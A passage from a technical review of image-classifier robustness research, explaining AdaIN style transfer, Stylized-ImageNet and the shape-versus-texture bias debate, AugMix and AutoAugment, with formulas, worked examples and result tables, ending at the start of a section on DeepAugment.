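The repainting method, adaptive instance normalization or AdaIN, comes from Huang and Belongie (2017), in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*. It has three steps:

1. **Encode.** A program feeds the photograph and the painting through the first few layers of VGG-19, a network already trained to classify images. For each picture, this produces a stack of feature channels. A channel is a grid of numbers showing how strongly one kind of visual pattern, such as a certain brushstroke, appears at each place in the picture.
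2. **Match.** In every channel, the program replaces the mean and spread of the photograph's numbers with those of the painting's.
3. **Decode.** A second network, the decoder, turns the altered channels back into a picture.

The formula for the second step is

$$x_{\text{new}} = m_{\text{painting}} + s_{\text{painting}} \times \frac{x_{\text{old}} - m_{\text{photo}}}{s_{\text{photo}}},$$

where $x_{\text{old}}$ is any number in one of the photograph's channels, and $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of that channel in the photograph or the painting.

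Suppose a channel responds to thick brushstrokes, and its values at four places in the photograph are 2, 2, 6 and 6. Their mean is 4 and their standard deviation is 2. In the painting, the same channel has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. Subtracting 4 and dividing by 2 gives −1, −1, 1 and 1. Multiplying by 3 and adding 10 gives 7, 7, 13 and 13. The channel's average response to brushstrokes now matches the painting's, but the layout of the scene survives because the last two places still have higher values than the first two, as in the photograph.

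Huang and Belongie trained the decoder on roughly 80,000 photographs and as many paintings. It could then apply any painting's style in a single pass. AdaIN is nearly a thousand times faster than the original style-transfer method, which repeatedly adjusts the output image and can take minutes. This speed made it practical to restyle all of ImageNet.

### Stylized-ImageNet

Geirhos and colleagues created Stylized-ImageNet by re-rendering every ImageNet picture once in the style of a painting picked at random from a collection of 79,434, keeping the original labels. Because the painting is chosen without regard to the object, the surface patterns in the new picture give almost no clue to the label.

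BagNets provided a check on whether stylization had removed local texture clues. These networks see only small patches of an image, so they cannot learn how the parts of an object fit together. A BagNet with 9×9-pixel patches had the right label among its five best guesses for 70.0% of ordinary images but only 10.0% of stylized ones. A full ResNet-50 scored 92.9% and 79.0% by the same measure.

A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs scored 16.4% on stylized ones, while one trained on stylized pictures scored 82.6% on ordinary photographs. Geirhos and colleagues took this as a sign that features learned from stylized pictures transfer well. However, they had started the second network from one already trained on ordinary ImageNet, which makes its score less surprising.

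### The cue-conflict test

To find out whether networks classify images by shape or texture, Geirhos and colleagues made pictures in which the two conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. They combined 160 photographs of objects with 48 pictures of textures to get 1,280 images in 16 everyday categories. They used the older, slower style transfer method so that the results would not depend on AdaIN alone. Ten people saw each image briefly and clicked on a category, after being told that there was no right or wrong answer.

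If $n_s$ is the number of answers that match the shape and $n_t$ the number that match the texture, then

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}.$$

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 22.1% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. A ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet had a shape bias of 81%. Another ten people were asked to go by texture and ignore shape, but they still showed a substantial shape bias.

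Networks also did much worse than people on silhouettes and line drawings, which have almost no texture. They might have failed because they were never trained on such pictures, so this result alone does not show a preference for texture. That concern applies less to the cue-conflict images, which look more like photographs.

The formula leaves out the many answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) later reran the test in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*. A standard ResNet-50's answer matched the shape for 11.7% of the images, the texture for 48.4%, and neither for the remaining 40%.

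### What stylized training gained and cost

Geirhos and colleagues compared four ways of training a ResNet-50:

| Training pictures | Clean accuracy | mCE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.13% | 76.7 |
| Stylized | 60.18% | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.59% | 69.3 |
| Both, then ordinary only | 76.72% | 73.8 |

Training on stylized images alone lowered clean accuracy by 16 points and made mCE slightly worse. Training on both stylized images and photographs lowered clean accuracy by only 1.5 points and reduced mCE by 7.4. Fine-tuning that network on ordinary photographs brought clean accuracy to just above the level of standard training, but more than half of the robustness gain disappeared. The fine-tuned network was also the best starting point for an object detector, raising its score from 70.7 to 75.1.

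The gain from mixed training was spread over more corruptions than the gain from noise training. On the 12 corruptions other than the three noise types, the average corruption error, calculated from the paper's results, fell from 75.5 to 69.9, about twice the improvement from Patch Gaussian. The corruption error for contrast, which noise training often increases, fell from 71.4 to 66.4.

Blur was the main weakness of the network trained only on stylized pictures. Its corruption error was 88.8 on defocus blur and 90.9 on zoom blur, compared with 74.7 and 79.9 for the standard network, although it was slightly lower on frosted glass. Geirhos and colleagues suggested that paintings contain much fine detail and that the network relied on sharp edges, which blur removes. Error was also much higher on brightness and JPEG compression. Adding ordinary photographs to the training data removed most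 of these increases. The network trained on both kinds of image did better than the standard one on 13 of the 15 corruptions and only slightly worse on zoom blur (80.5) and brightness (57.8).

### The argument that shape makes networks robust

Geirhos and colleagues argued that noise, rain and snow easily disturb an object's texture but leave its shape relatively stable, so a network that recognises objects by shape should cope better with all of them. This would also explain why distorted pictures so rarely confuse people, who rely on shape. The argument also explains why stylized training helped with distortions the network had never seen, whereas in the group's earlier study of people and networks, training on one distortion rarely helped with another. One would expect this difference if stylized training had changed the network's whole way of recognising objects.

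Stylizing the training set makes texture useless as a clue, but it also shows the network an enormous variety of colours, contrasts and surface patterns. Either effect could produce the robustness, which weakens the argument that shape bias is the cause. The results in the table already raise some doubt, because the network with a shape bias of 81% had no better mCE than the ordinary one. Its clean error was much higher, so corruption added fewer mistakes, but the difference in clean error makes it hard to tell how much the shape bias helped.

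### Separating shape from style

Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, designed an experiment to separate the effect of shape bias from the effect of varied styles. They used edge maps, black-and-white line drawings that an edge-detecting network makes from photographs. Edge maps keep an object's shape and remove its texture without adding variety of style. If shape bias makes networks robust, training on edge maps should also improve robustness.

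To limit computation, the study used 20 ImageNet classes, with about 25,800 training images, and a small 18-layer ResNet. Every network except the ordinary baseline was trained first on one kind of altered image and then on altered images together with ordinary photographs. All the networks reached about 87% accuracy on clean images, so differences in clean accuracy could not explain differences under corruption. The shape and texture columns show how many of 100 cue-conflict images each network classified by shape or by texture.

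| Altered training pictures | Shape | Texture | Accuracy on 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Stylized edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylized photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6% |
| Stylized edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

Training on edge maps made the network choose the shape four times as often as ordinary training did, but its accuracy on corrupted images fell by almost three points. Applying the styles of paintings to the edge maps raised accuracy by about ten points. The most robust network was trained on an even blend of each photograph and its stylized edge map. It chose the shape less often than every other network except the one with ordinary training.

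Whether edge maps give a stronger shape bias than stylized photographs depends on the measure. Mummadi and colleagues counted shape answers, which gives 46 for edge maps and 34 for stylized photographs. The original formula divides that count by all answers that match either the shape or the texture, which gives 75% for edge maps and 94% for stylized photographs. But a separate test supports their ranking. They cut pictures into a 4×4 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the overall shape and keeps the texture. The edge-map network classified 28% of these correctly and the stylized one 36%, so the edge-map network depended more on shape. Their main result holds under either measure, since the blended pictures gave the best robustness with a modest shape bias, and edge maps gave the worst robustness with a much higher shape bias.

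Another variant took its styles from other photographs in the training set instead of paintings. This worked nearly as well, so the pictures do not need to look like art. Mummadi and colleagues concluded that stylization is simply a strong form of data augmentation, and that the shape bias is mostly a by-product. Stylization works best when the resulting images vary a lot in appearance but still resemble natural ones. Other researchers have since used it as augmentation, combining it with AugMix or applying it to computer-generated training pictures.

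The pattern from this small test of 20 classes also appeared with 200. The network trained on edge maps and then stylized photographs classified images by shape more often than the one trained on stylized photographs alone (337 against 273 of 880 images), but was less accurate on corrupted images (47.7% against 52.4%). Larger and differently designed networks gave similar results. The experiments show that a stronger shape bias is not enough to make a network robust, but they do not rule out that it helps when the training images are also varied.

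### Where texture bias comes from

A preference for texture in ordinary networks could come from their architecture or their training data. Hermann and colleagues tested this by training networks on images with conflicting cues, with one copy trained to name the shape and another to name the texture. One set of images showed a large letter made of small copies of a different letter, so the two tasks differed only in scale. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, so their architecture did not prevent them from using shape.

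Training on ImageNet seemed to cause the low shape bias, and random cropping, a routine augmentation, was partly responsible. The crops can be as small as 8% of the photograph's area. A small crop of a dog may contain only fur, so the outline becomes a less reliable clue. When Hermann and colleagues used centre crops instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, but its clean accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

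Other simple augmentations had the opposite effect to random crops. Each row below adds one change to those above it. The sketches are hand-drawn pictures of ImageNet objects.

| ResNet-50 training | Shape bias | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with random crops | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| + colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| + Gaussian blur | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
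| + Gaussian noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| + crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| + altering more of the pictures | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| + three times as much training | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

So a network can become biased toward shape without training on stylized pictures. Hermann and colleagues pointed out that the shape-biased networks did better on sketches. Judging by the table, though, shape bias was probably not the main reason. Colour distortion alone produced most of the improvement, while shape bias rose by only six points. From the fifth row to the last, shape bias rose by more than 13 points, but accuracy on sketches stayed about the same.

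Shape bias and robustness can rise together without the first causing the second. For example, adding Gaussian noise to standard training raised shape bias from 19.5% to 30.7%. It also improves accuracy on noisy images, but only because the network has trained on such images.

Ordinary networks also seem to encode more information about shape than their classifications reflect. Hermann and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to the internal signals of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. The classifier could identify the shape in 77.9% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 65.6%, even though AlexNet itself mostly classified them by texture. Mummadi and colleagues found something similar for robustness. They kept almost all of an ordinary network fixed and retrained only the parameters that rescale and shift its feature channels. Retraining these on blurred images raised the network's accuracy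 on Gaussian blur from 43% to 77%. Retraining them on stylized images instead made the network classify by shape about twice as often. Augmentation may therefore work largely by changing how much weight a network gives to features it already has.

*A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (2024) adds to the evidence that training data affect shape bias. It reports that CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, was biased toward shape, and that fine-tuning it on ImageNet weakened this bias.

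### Does shape bias predict robustness?

Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, tested 48 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in how they were trained. Networks with a stronger shape bias were less accurate on ordinary photographs. Among networks trained without adversarial training, shape bias had no clear connection with accuracy on corrupted images, but a moderate one with accuracy on a group of tests made up of ImageNet-R, sketches and stylized photographs. This makes sense, because drawings and paintings lack the textures of real objects.

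Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila (2024), in *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*, found a similar split. They trained ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes with each of 39 augmentations in turn. As shape bias rose, accuracy usually improved on changes of style, such as sketches and silhouettes, and fell on noise, blur and other degradations. The first trend is partly circular, because one of the five style tests used the same cue-conflict images as the measure of shape bias. Some of the most useful augmentations had no obvious connection with shape or texture. For example, shifting the image sideways raised average accuracy over all the tests from 38.9% to 42.8%, and darkening it helped even more.

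*ODF-Net* (2026), a study of recognition in degraded images, still repeats the original explanation that stylized training shifts networks towards shape and improves robustness. *Suppress and Diversify* also describes texture bias as an important factor, but notes that large-scale tests contradict several such explanations.

More recent work has questioned whether the cue-conflict test measures texture bias. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) points out three problems with the test. The "texture" in the images often includes colours and pieces of outline. It covers the background as well as the object, so it takes up more of the image than the shape does. And participants in the original experiment answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

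Burgert and colleagues instead tested 20 people and a range of networks on pictures with one kind of information removed at a time, and measured the share of normal accuracy that remained. They removed texture by smoothing surfaces while keeping edges, and overall shape by cutting the pictures into a 3×3 grid and shuffling the pieces. A finer 6×6 grid also broke up local shapes such as an ear or a wheel.

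| | Texture removed | Overall shape removed | Local shape removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% |

By this measure, the standard ResNet-50 depended mostly on local shape. Removing texture hurt its performance about as much as removing overall shape. The modern training method, which includes stronger augmentation, made the same network much less dependent on local shape. The test is imperfect because smoothing leaves some texture behind and shuffling creates artificial edges that could themselves cause errors. Networks trained with blanked-out patches may also have an advantage on shuffled pictures. Even so, the results make it hard to argue that ordinary networks ignore shape.

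In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many cue-conflict images are hard to recognise at all. When networks could choose from all the ImageNet labels, they named the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21%. The shape-bias formula doesn't capture this, because a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. A network's shape bias can also rise just because it has become worse at recognising textures.

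Kim and colleagues therefore built a test with separate shape and texture pictures that people could recognise easily, and scored the two kinds separately. For each picture, a network gets 1 if the right label is its best guess, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on. Among 32 versions of ResNet-50, those that were more accurate on ordinary photographs made better use of both shape and texture. Adversarial training, which had greatly raised shape bias on the old test, did not improve the use of either. The negative relation that Gavrikov and Keuper found between shape bias and ordinary accuracy may therefore be partly due to how the old test is scored. Kim and colleagues did not compare their scores with accuracy on corrupted photographs, so the edge-map experiments remain the most direct evidence about corruption.

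## AugMix: mixing chains of simple edits

AugMix, which Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2019, is designed to produce the same mix of variety and natural appearance that worked best in stylized training, but without paintings or a second network. It makes several copies of each training photograph, alters them with simple edits such as a small rotation, and averages them with the original. A consistency loss penalizes the classifier for giving different predictions on the original and the altered versions. On CIFAR-10, AugMix more than halved the error on corrupted images and left the error on clean images about the same.

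### AutoAugment and the choice of edits

AugMix takes its edits from *AutoAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2018), an earlier method for improving clean accuracy. *AutoAugment* used an automatic search to decide which edits to apply to training pictures, how strongly and how often. The search covered 16 edits, each with 10 possible strengths and 11 possible probabilities of use. Two edits in a row made a sub-policy, and five sub-policies made a policy, which gave about $(16 \times 10 \times 11)^{10} \approx 2.9 \times 10^{32}$ possible policies.

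A controller network proposed a policy and a small classifier trained with that policy. The classifier's accuracy on held-out images was the reward used to improve the controller. After about 15,000 policies on each dataset, Cubuk and colleagues combined the best five into a list of 25 sub-policies. For each training image, a program picks one of these at random. The final policy lowered the best published error on CIFAR-10 from 2.1% to 1.5%, but the search took about 5,000 GPU hours for CIFAR-10 and 15,000 for ImageNet.

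AugMix uses the edits without the search. Without the five that might overlap with ImageNet-C (contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout), and with no noise or blur, nine edits remained:

- sliding the picture horizontally or vertically
- slanting it horizontally or vertically
- rotating it
- posterizing, which reduces the number of brightness levels
- solarizing, which inverts the brighter pixels
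- equalizing, which spreads the brightness values evenly over the available range
- autocontrast, which stretches them so that the darkest becomes black and the lightest white

The last two still change a picture's contrast, so the separation from the test corruptions is not perfect.

For a fair comparison, Hendrycks and colleagues also removed the overlapping edits from AutoAugment and called the filtered version AutoAugment*. This may have weakened it considerably, because colour and brightness had been among the four edits that the search chose most often on CIFAR-10. On a Wide ResNet, AutoAugment* reduced error on CIFAR-10-C only from 26.9% to 23.9%. Yin and colleagues, who had removed just the brightness and contrast edits, saw a drop about three times as large, although other differences in training may have contributed.

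A second comparison method, Random AutoAugment*, gives each picture a randomly chosen policy made from the same edits as AugMix. It needs no search, so it shows how much random editing achieves without mixing.

### How AugMix builds a picture

To make one altered picture, the program goes through three steps:

1. **Edit.** It makes three copies of the original and puts each through its own chain of one, two or three random edits. It also picks the strength of each edit at random, so a rotation might be 2° in one direction or 15° in the other.
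2. **Mix.** It draws three random weights that add up to 1 and takes the weighted average of the three edited copies, pixel by pixel.
3. **Blend.** It draws a random number $m$ between 0 and 1, and blends the result with the original in that proportion.

The formula for the finished picture is

$$x_{\text{augmix}} = m\,x_{\text{orig}} + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,\text{chain}_i(x_{\text{orig}}).$$

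The weights $w_1, w_2, w_3$ come from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to draw random shares of a whole, and $m$ comes from a Beta distribution, the two-share version. At the default setting, every split is equally likely.

Suppose that a pixel has a brightness of 100 in the original, and that the three chains change it to 120, 80 and 200. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the mixture is

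$$0.5 \times 120 + 0.3 \times 80 + 0.2 \times 200 = 124.$$

If $m = 0.4$, the final value is $0.4 \times 100 + 0.6 \times 124 = 114.4$.

Applying many edits in a row also adds variety, but the picture soon becomes hard to recognise because each edit works on the output of the one before and the damage builds up. If a slide moves a dog's head out of the frame, no later edit brings it back. In AugMix, every chain starts from the original and has at most three edits. Averaging then dilutes the damage from any single chain. In the example, the third chain doubled the pixel's brightness, but the final value rose by only 14.4. The original also makes up half of the finished picture on average, so its outlines usually remain visible, though $m$ can occasionally be close to zero.

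Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, support this account by calculating how far several augmentations move a picture's pixel values. On CIFAR-100, about 10% of AugMix pictures stayed within a small fixed distance of the original, compared with about 4% for RandAugment, which uses similar edits without averaging the results, and none for a form of style transfer.

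AugMix also differs from Mixup, an older method with a similar name. *An overview of mixing augmentation methods and augmentation strategies* (Lewy and Mańdziuk, 2021) explains that Mixup takes a weighted average of two different photographs and of their labels. A blend of a cat and a dog might have the label "60% cat, 40% dog". AugMix blends only versions of the same photograph, so the label does not change.

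### The consistency loss

For each training photograph, the program makes two AugMix versions and runs the classifier on all three pictures. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(p_{\text{orig}}, y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(p_{\text{orig}};\, p_{1};\, p_{2}),$$

where $p_{\text{orig}}$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities that the classifier assigns to the possible labels for the original and the two altered versions, $y$ is the correct label, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term is the ordinary classification loss, and it covers only the unaltered photograph. The altered versions affect training only through the second term, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much the three predictions disagree.

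To calculate it, one first averages the predictions to get $M = (p_{\text{orig}} + p_1 + p_2)/3$. One then measures how far each prediction is from $M$ and averages the three results:

$$\mathrm{JS} = \tfrac{1}{3}\big(\mathrm{KL}[p_{\text{orig}} \| M] + \mathrm{KL}[p_1 \| M] + \mathrm{KL}[p_2 \| M]\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}[p \| M] = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{M_i}.$$

Take a classifier with only two labels, cat and dog, whose predictions for the three pictures are (0.9, 0.1), (0.6, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.7). Their average is (0.6, 0.4). The distances are:

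- original: $0.9 \ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 \ln(0.1/0.4) \approx 0.226$
- first altered version: 0, because its prediction equals the average
- second altered version: $0.3 \ln(0.3/0.6) + 0.7 \ln(0.7/0.4) \approx 0.184$

The divergence is their average, about 0.137. If all three predictions were the same, it would be zero.

If the photograph shows a cat, the classification loss is only $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.105$, because the classifier is already confident and correct on the original. Ordinary training would therefore change the classifier little. The consistency loss still changes it, because the classifier classifies one of the altered versions as a dog.

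With three predictions, the Jensen-Shannon divergence cannot exceed $\ln 3$, or about 1.10. The KL divergence between two predictions has no upper limit, so a penalty based on it could become very large for a single badly distorted picture. Hendrycks and colleagues also tried comparing the original with only one altered version, but this worked less well.

### Results on corrupted images

Hendrycks and colleagues first tested AugMix by training four kinds of network on small images. The table shows the average error rates. CIFAR-100-C is the 100-category CIFAR-100 dataset with the usual corruptions applied, and CutMix pastes part of one photograph into another.

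| Training | Clean CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.4% | 29.0% | 55.6% |
| Cutout | 4.9% | 30.2% | 56.1% |
| Mixup | 5.2% | 23.5% | 52.6% |
| CutMix | 5.0% | 30.3% | 55.5% |
| AutoAugment* | 5.0% | 26.0% | 52.5% |
| Adversarial training | 17.3% | 27.2% | 55.2% |
| AugMix | 5.1% | 12.5% | 38.3% |

AugMix reduced error on every corruption at every severity, with the same settings for both datasets. Cutout and CutMix lowered clean error but slightly raised error on CIFAR-10-C, so an augmentation that helps with ordinary photographs may not help with corrupted ones. On the frequency heat maps used to study noise training, an AugMix network was much less sensitive to middle and high frequencies than an ordinary network, and it stayed robust to the lowest frequencies.

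The improvement on ImageNet was proportionally smaller, but still larger than that of any other method compared. All the networks below are ResNet-50s. Patch Uniform is Patch Gaussian with uniform noise instead of Gaussian noise, and MaxBlur pooling changes the network itself to smooth its internal signals.

| Training | Clean error | mCE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.9% | 80.6 |
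| Random AutoAugment* | 23.6% | 76.1 |
| Patch Uniform | 24.5% | 74.3 |
| MaxBlur pooling | 23.0% | 73.4 |
| Stylized images | 27.2% | 73.3 |
| AutoAugment* | 22.8% | 72.7 |
| AugMix | 22.4% | 68.4 |
| AugMix + stylized images | 25.2% | 64.9 |

Adding stylized images to AugMix lowered the mCE further but raised clean error by almost three points. The paper's text reports an mCE of 64.1 for this combination, but its results for the 15 corruptions average 64.9.

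Unlike noise training, AugMix helped about as much with other corruptions as with noise. The average corruption error on the 12 non-noise corruptions, calculated from the published results, fell from 80.8 to 69.1. Performance on fog and contrast, which often gets worse with noise training, improved. AutoAugment* did better than AugMix on fog, brightness and especially pixelation, where its corruption error was 57, compared with 69 for AugMix.

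The largest improvements were on contrast (from 79 to 58) and motion blur (from 84 to 66). Random AutoAugment*, which uses the same edits, only lowered contrast to 75 and motion blur to about 82, so the edits alone do not explain these gains. Later critics pointed out that a blend of slightly shifted copies looks a lot like motion blur, so averaging may be part of the reason.

Longer training may also explain part of AugMix's lead. The AugMix and AutoAugment networks trained for 180 passes through the data, which seems to be more than the others did. But AutoAugment* trained for just as long, and AugMix still beat it by more than four points.

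### Prediction stability on ImageNet-P

A classifier can be right on average and still change its answer when a picture moves slightly. Hendrycks and Dietterich created a second benchmark, ImageNet-P, to measure this. They turned each validation photograph into sequences of more than 30 frames, in which the picture changes slightly from frame to frame. In one sequence, it slides sideways by one pixel per frame.

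There are ten kinds of change: Gaussian noise, shot noise, motion blur, zoom blur, snow, brightness, sliding, rotation, tilt and scale. For each kind, the flip probability is the share of neighbouring frames on which the classifier's answers differ:

$$\mathrm{FP} = \frac{1}{N(n-1)} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j=2}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[f(x_j^{(i)}) \neq f(x_{j-1}^{(i)})\big],$$

where $N$ is the number of sequences, $n$ is the number of frames in each, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the two answers differ and 0 when they match. In the noise sequences, each frame has fresh noise, so the comparison is with the clean photograph instead of the previous frame. Dividing by AlexNet's flip probability and averaging over the ten kinds gives the mean flip rate, usually written as a percentage. A score of 50 means that the classifier changes its answer about half as often as AlexNet.

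AugMix reduced ResNet-50's mean flip rate from 57.2 to 37.4. The next best method, Patch Uniform, reached 45.3. It did better than AugMix on the two noise types but worse on the other eight. Adding stylized images to AugMix worsened the flip rate slightly, to 38.9, even though it improved the mCE.

Sliding and rotation are among AugMix's edits, so the network had trained on two of the test's ten kinds of change. Over the other eight, the average flip rate fell from 59.5 to 39.5, about the same improvement as over all ten, so this overlap does not account for the result. The consistency loss probably contributed a good deal, because it trains the network for almost exactly what ImageNet-P measures.

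Stability does not measure accuracy, since a classifier that labelled every picture "dog" would have a perfect score. On the small-image version of the test, adversarial training reduced the flip probability from 4.3% to 2.2%, but its clean error was 17.3%. AugMix had a flip probability of 1.6% and a clean error of 5.1%.

### Calibration

Hendrycks and colleagues also tested whether the classifier's confidence matched its accuracy. A calibrated classifier is right 70% of the time on the pictures for which it is 70% confident. They measured the typical gap with the RMS (root mean square) calibration error,

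$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_C\big[(P(Y = \hat{Y} \mid C = c) - c)^2\big]},$$

where $c$ is the classifier's confidence, $\hat{Y}$ its answer and $Y$ the correct label. In practice, they sorted the predictions by confidence, divided them into groups of 100, and compared average confidence with accuracy in each group. A classifier that is 90% confident about every picture but right on only 70% of them has an error of 20%.

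| Training | Calibration error, clean CIFAR-10 | Calibration error, CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.7% | 23.0% |
| AutoAugment* | 4.6% | 17.4% |
| Adversarial training | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| Mixup | 13.9% | 11.4% |
| AugMix | 3.6% | 8.5% |

Corruption made the standard networks heavily overconfident on average. Mixup and adversarial training halved this overconfidence on corrupted images but roughly doubled the calibration error on clean ones, while AugMix improved calibration on both.

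When AugMix was combined with ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks, calibration error on ImageNet-C stayed nearly level as the corruptions became more severe. Classification error still rose, but the networks became less confident as they made more mistakes. This addresses the worry about systems that fail while appearing certain. It does not make their answers more useful, since a classifier that guesses at random and reports very low confidence is also well calibrated.

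### Which parts do the work

Hendrycks and colleagues tested what each part of AugMix contributes by training a Wide ResNet with different combinations of random edits, mixing and the consistency loss.

| Training | Error on CIFAR-10-C | Error on CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.9% | 53.3% |
| Random edits | 17.0% | 43.6% |
| Random edits + consistency loss | 14.7% | 40.8% |
| Random edits + mixing | 13.1% | 39.8% |
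| Random edits + mixing + consistency loss (AugMix) | 11.2% | 35.9% |

Random edits alone (Random AutoAugment*) cut the error on CIFAR-10-C by almost ten points, out of a total reduction of nearly 16. Mixing cut it by another 3.5 to 3.9 points, depending on whether the consistency loss was also used, and the loss cut it by about two. Mixing and the consistency loss, which distinguish AugMix from earlier methods, both help, but on small images most of the benefit comes from the variety of the edits. Random AutoAugment* also did far better than the searched AutoAugment*, which had an error of 23.9% on the same network.

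On ImageNet, by contrast, random edits lowered the mCE by only 4.5 of AugMix's total 12.2 points, and they did worse than AutoAugment*. Mixing and the consistency loss therefore seem to matter more on large photographs, although the longer training may account for some of this.

Too much mixing can increase error. When the researchers applied AugMix on top of Mixup, error on CIFAR-10-C rose from 11.2% to 13.3%. They suggested that some of the blended pictures looked like members of another class. Strong colour changes can cause a similar problem by making one species of bird look like another. Changing the number of chains, their length or the mixing weights had little effect on the mCE.

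### Comparing scores from different papers

AugMix has two commonly cited scores on ImageNet-C, 68.4 and 65.3. Hendrycks and colleagues report the second in the supplement to *The Many Faces of Robustness*, where they use the lower baseline of 76.7 and explain that the network with the higher baseline, 80.6, came from "a different codebase". The trained network that the AugMix researchers released also scores 65.3, according to a copy of their instructions on the software index Ecosyste.ms.

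The improvement is similar in both papers, at 12.2 points in the first and 11.4 in the second. But comparing the later baseline with the earlier AugMix score would give a gain of only 8.3 points, and comparing the earlier baseline with the later AugMix score would give 15.3.

A more recent test raises a bigger question about how reliable the ImageNet gain is. Yoo and Yoon trained their own networks with AugMix and confirmed the result on small images, where error on CIFAR-10-C fell from 30.5% to 15.2%. On ImageNet-C, however, the score was practically unchanged, at 69.37 without AugMix and 69.34 with it. Differences in training could explain the conflict with the original results, but if the gain depends that much on the setup, users can't assume they will get it.

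This result also weakens Yoo and Yoon's own theory. They argue that augmentations make networks robust by producing many pictures close to the original, which leads training to "flat" solutions, where small changes to the network's numbers hardly affect its loss. AugMix produced the most such pictures on ImageNet but didn't help there. DeepAugment, which passes photographs through damaged neural networks, produced almost as many and improved the score by nearly 13 points. Staying close to the original may help keep pictures recognisable, but it evidently isn't enough to make a network robust.

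### AugMix today

Widely used software now includes AugMix, but often not in its original form. The documentation for torchvision, PyTorch's image library, describes only the image-editing part, so users who want the consistency loss have to add it themselves. By default, torchvision also restores the brightness, contrast, colour and sharpness edits that the researchers had removed. Someone who trains with the default settings and then tests on ImageNet-C is therefore breaking the benchmark's rule, perhaps without knowing it.

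The documentation for Composer, a library for training neural networks, calls the full set of edits "incompatible" with testing on ImageNet-C. Composer also leaves out the consistency loss, because it requires the classifier to process three pictures instead of one at each step. Without the loss, Composer's developers saw clean accuracy on ImageNet rise by about 0.5 points, compared with 1.5 in the original paper. The edits alone made training take 1.1 to 10 times as long, depending on the hardware and the model.

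AugMix is missing from some leading recipes for ordinary accuracy, perhaps partly because of the computation it requires. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* notes that PyTorch's best image classifiers use Mixup, CutMix, random patch erasing, and TrivialAugment, a simpler way of choosing random edits. AugMix remains more prominent for robustness on small images, where the top-ranked method, NoisyMix, includes both AugMix's mixed images and its consistency loss.

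Later methods have extended AugMix's idea of mixing to styles and spatial changes, according to *Suppress and Diversify*. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) describes RobustAugMix, which replaces one of the two altered pictures in the consistency loss with an adversarial example. On X-ray images, this improved classifiers' clean accuracy and their robustness to both noise and attacks, though it protected less against attacks than adversarial training does.

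AugMix is still a standard baseline for new methods, including on models pretrained on very large image collections. For example, *InstructMixup* (2026) compares its augmentation with AugMix when fine-tuning two such models, CLIP and DINOv2, to tell bird species apart.

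## DeepAugment: distorting images with altered neural networks

DeepAugment, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, varies training images using neural networks that take in a picture and return a picture, rather than the nine simple edits AugMix uses. A program randomly alters such a network, passes training photographs through it and saves the distorted pictures. On ImageNet-C, DeepAugment lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 60.4, and adding AugMix lowered it to 53.6.

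### Networks that turn pictures into pictures

DeepAugment uses two of these image-to-image networks, both of which already existed for other purposes:

- **CAE**, a compressive autoencoder, compresses and restores images. Its first half reduces a picture to a smaller set of numbers, and its second half rebuilds the picture from them.
- **EDSR**, a super-resolution network, takes a low-resolution picture and produces a larger, sharper one by filling in likely detail.

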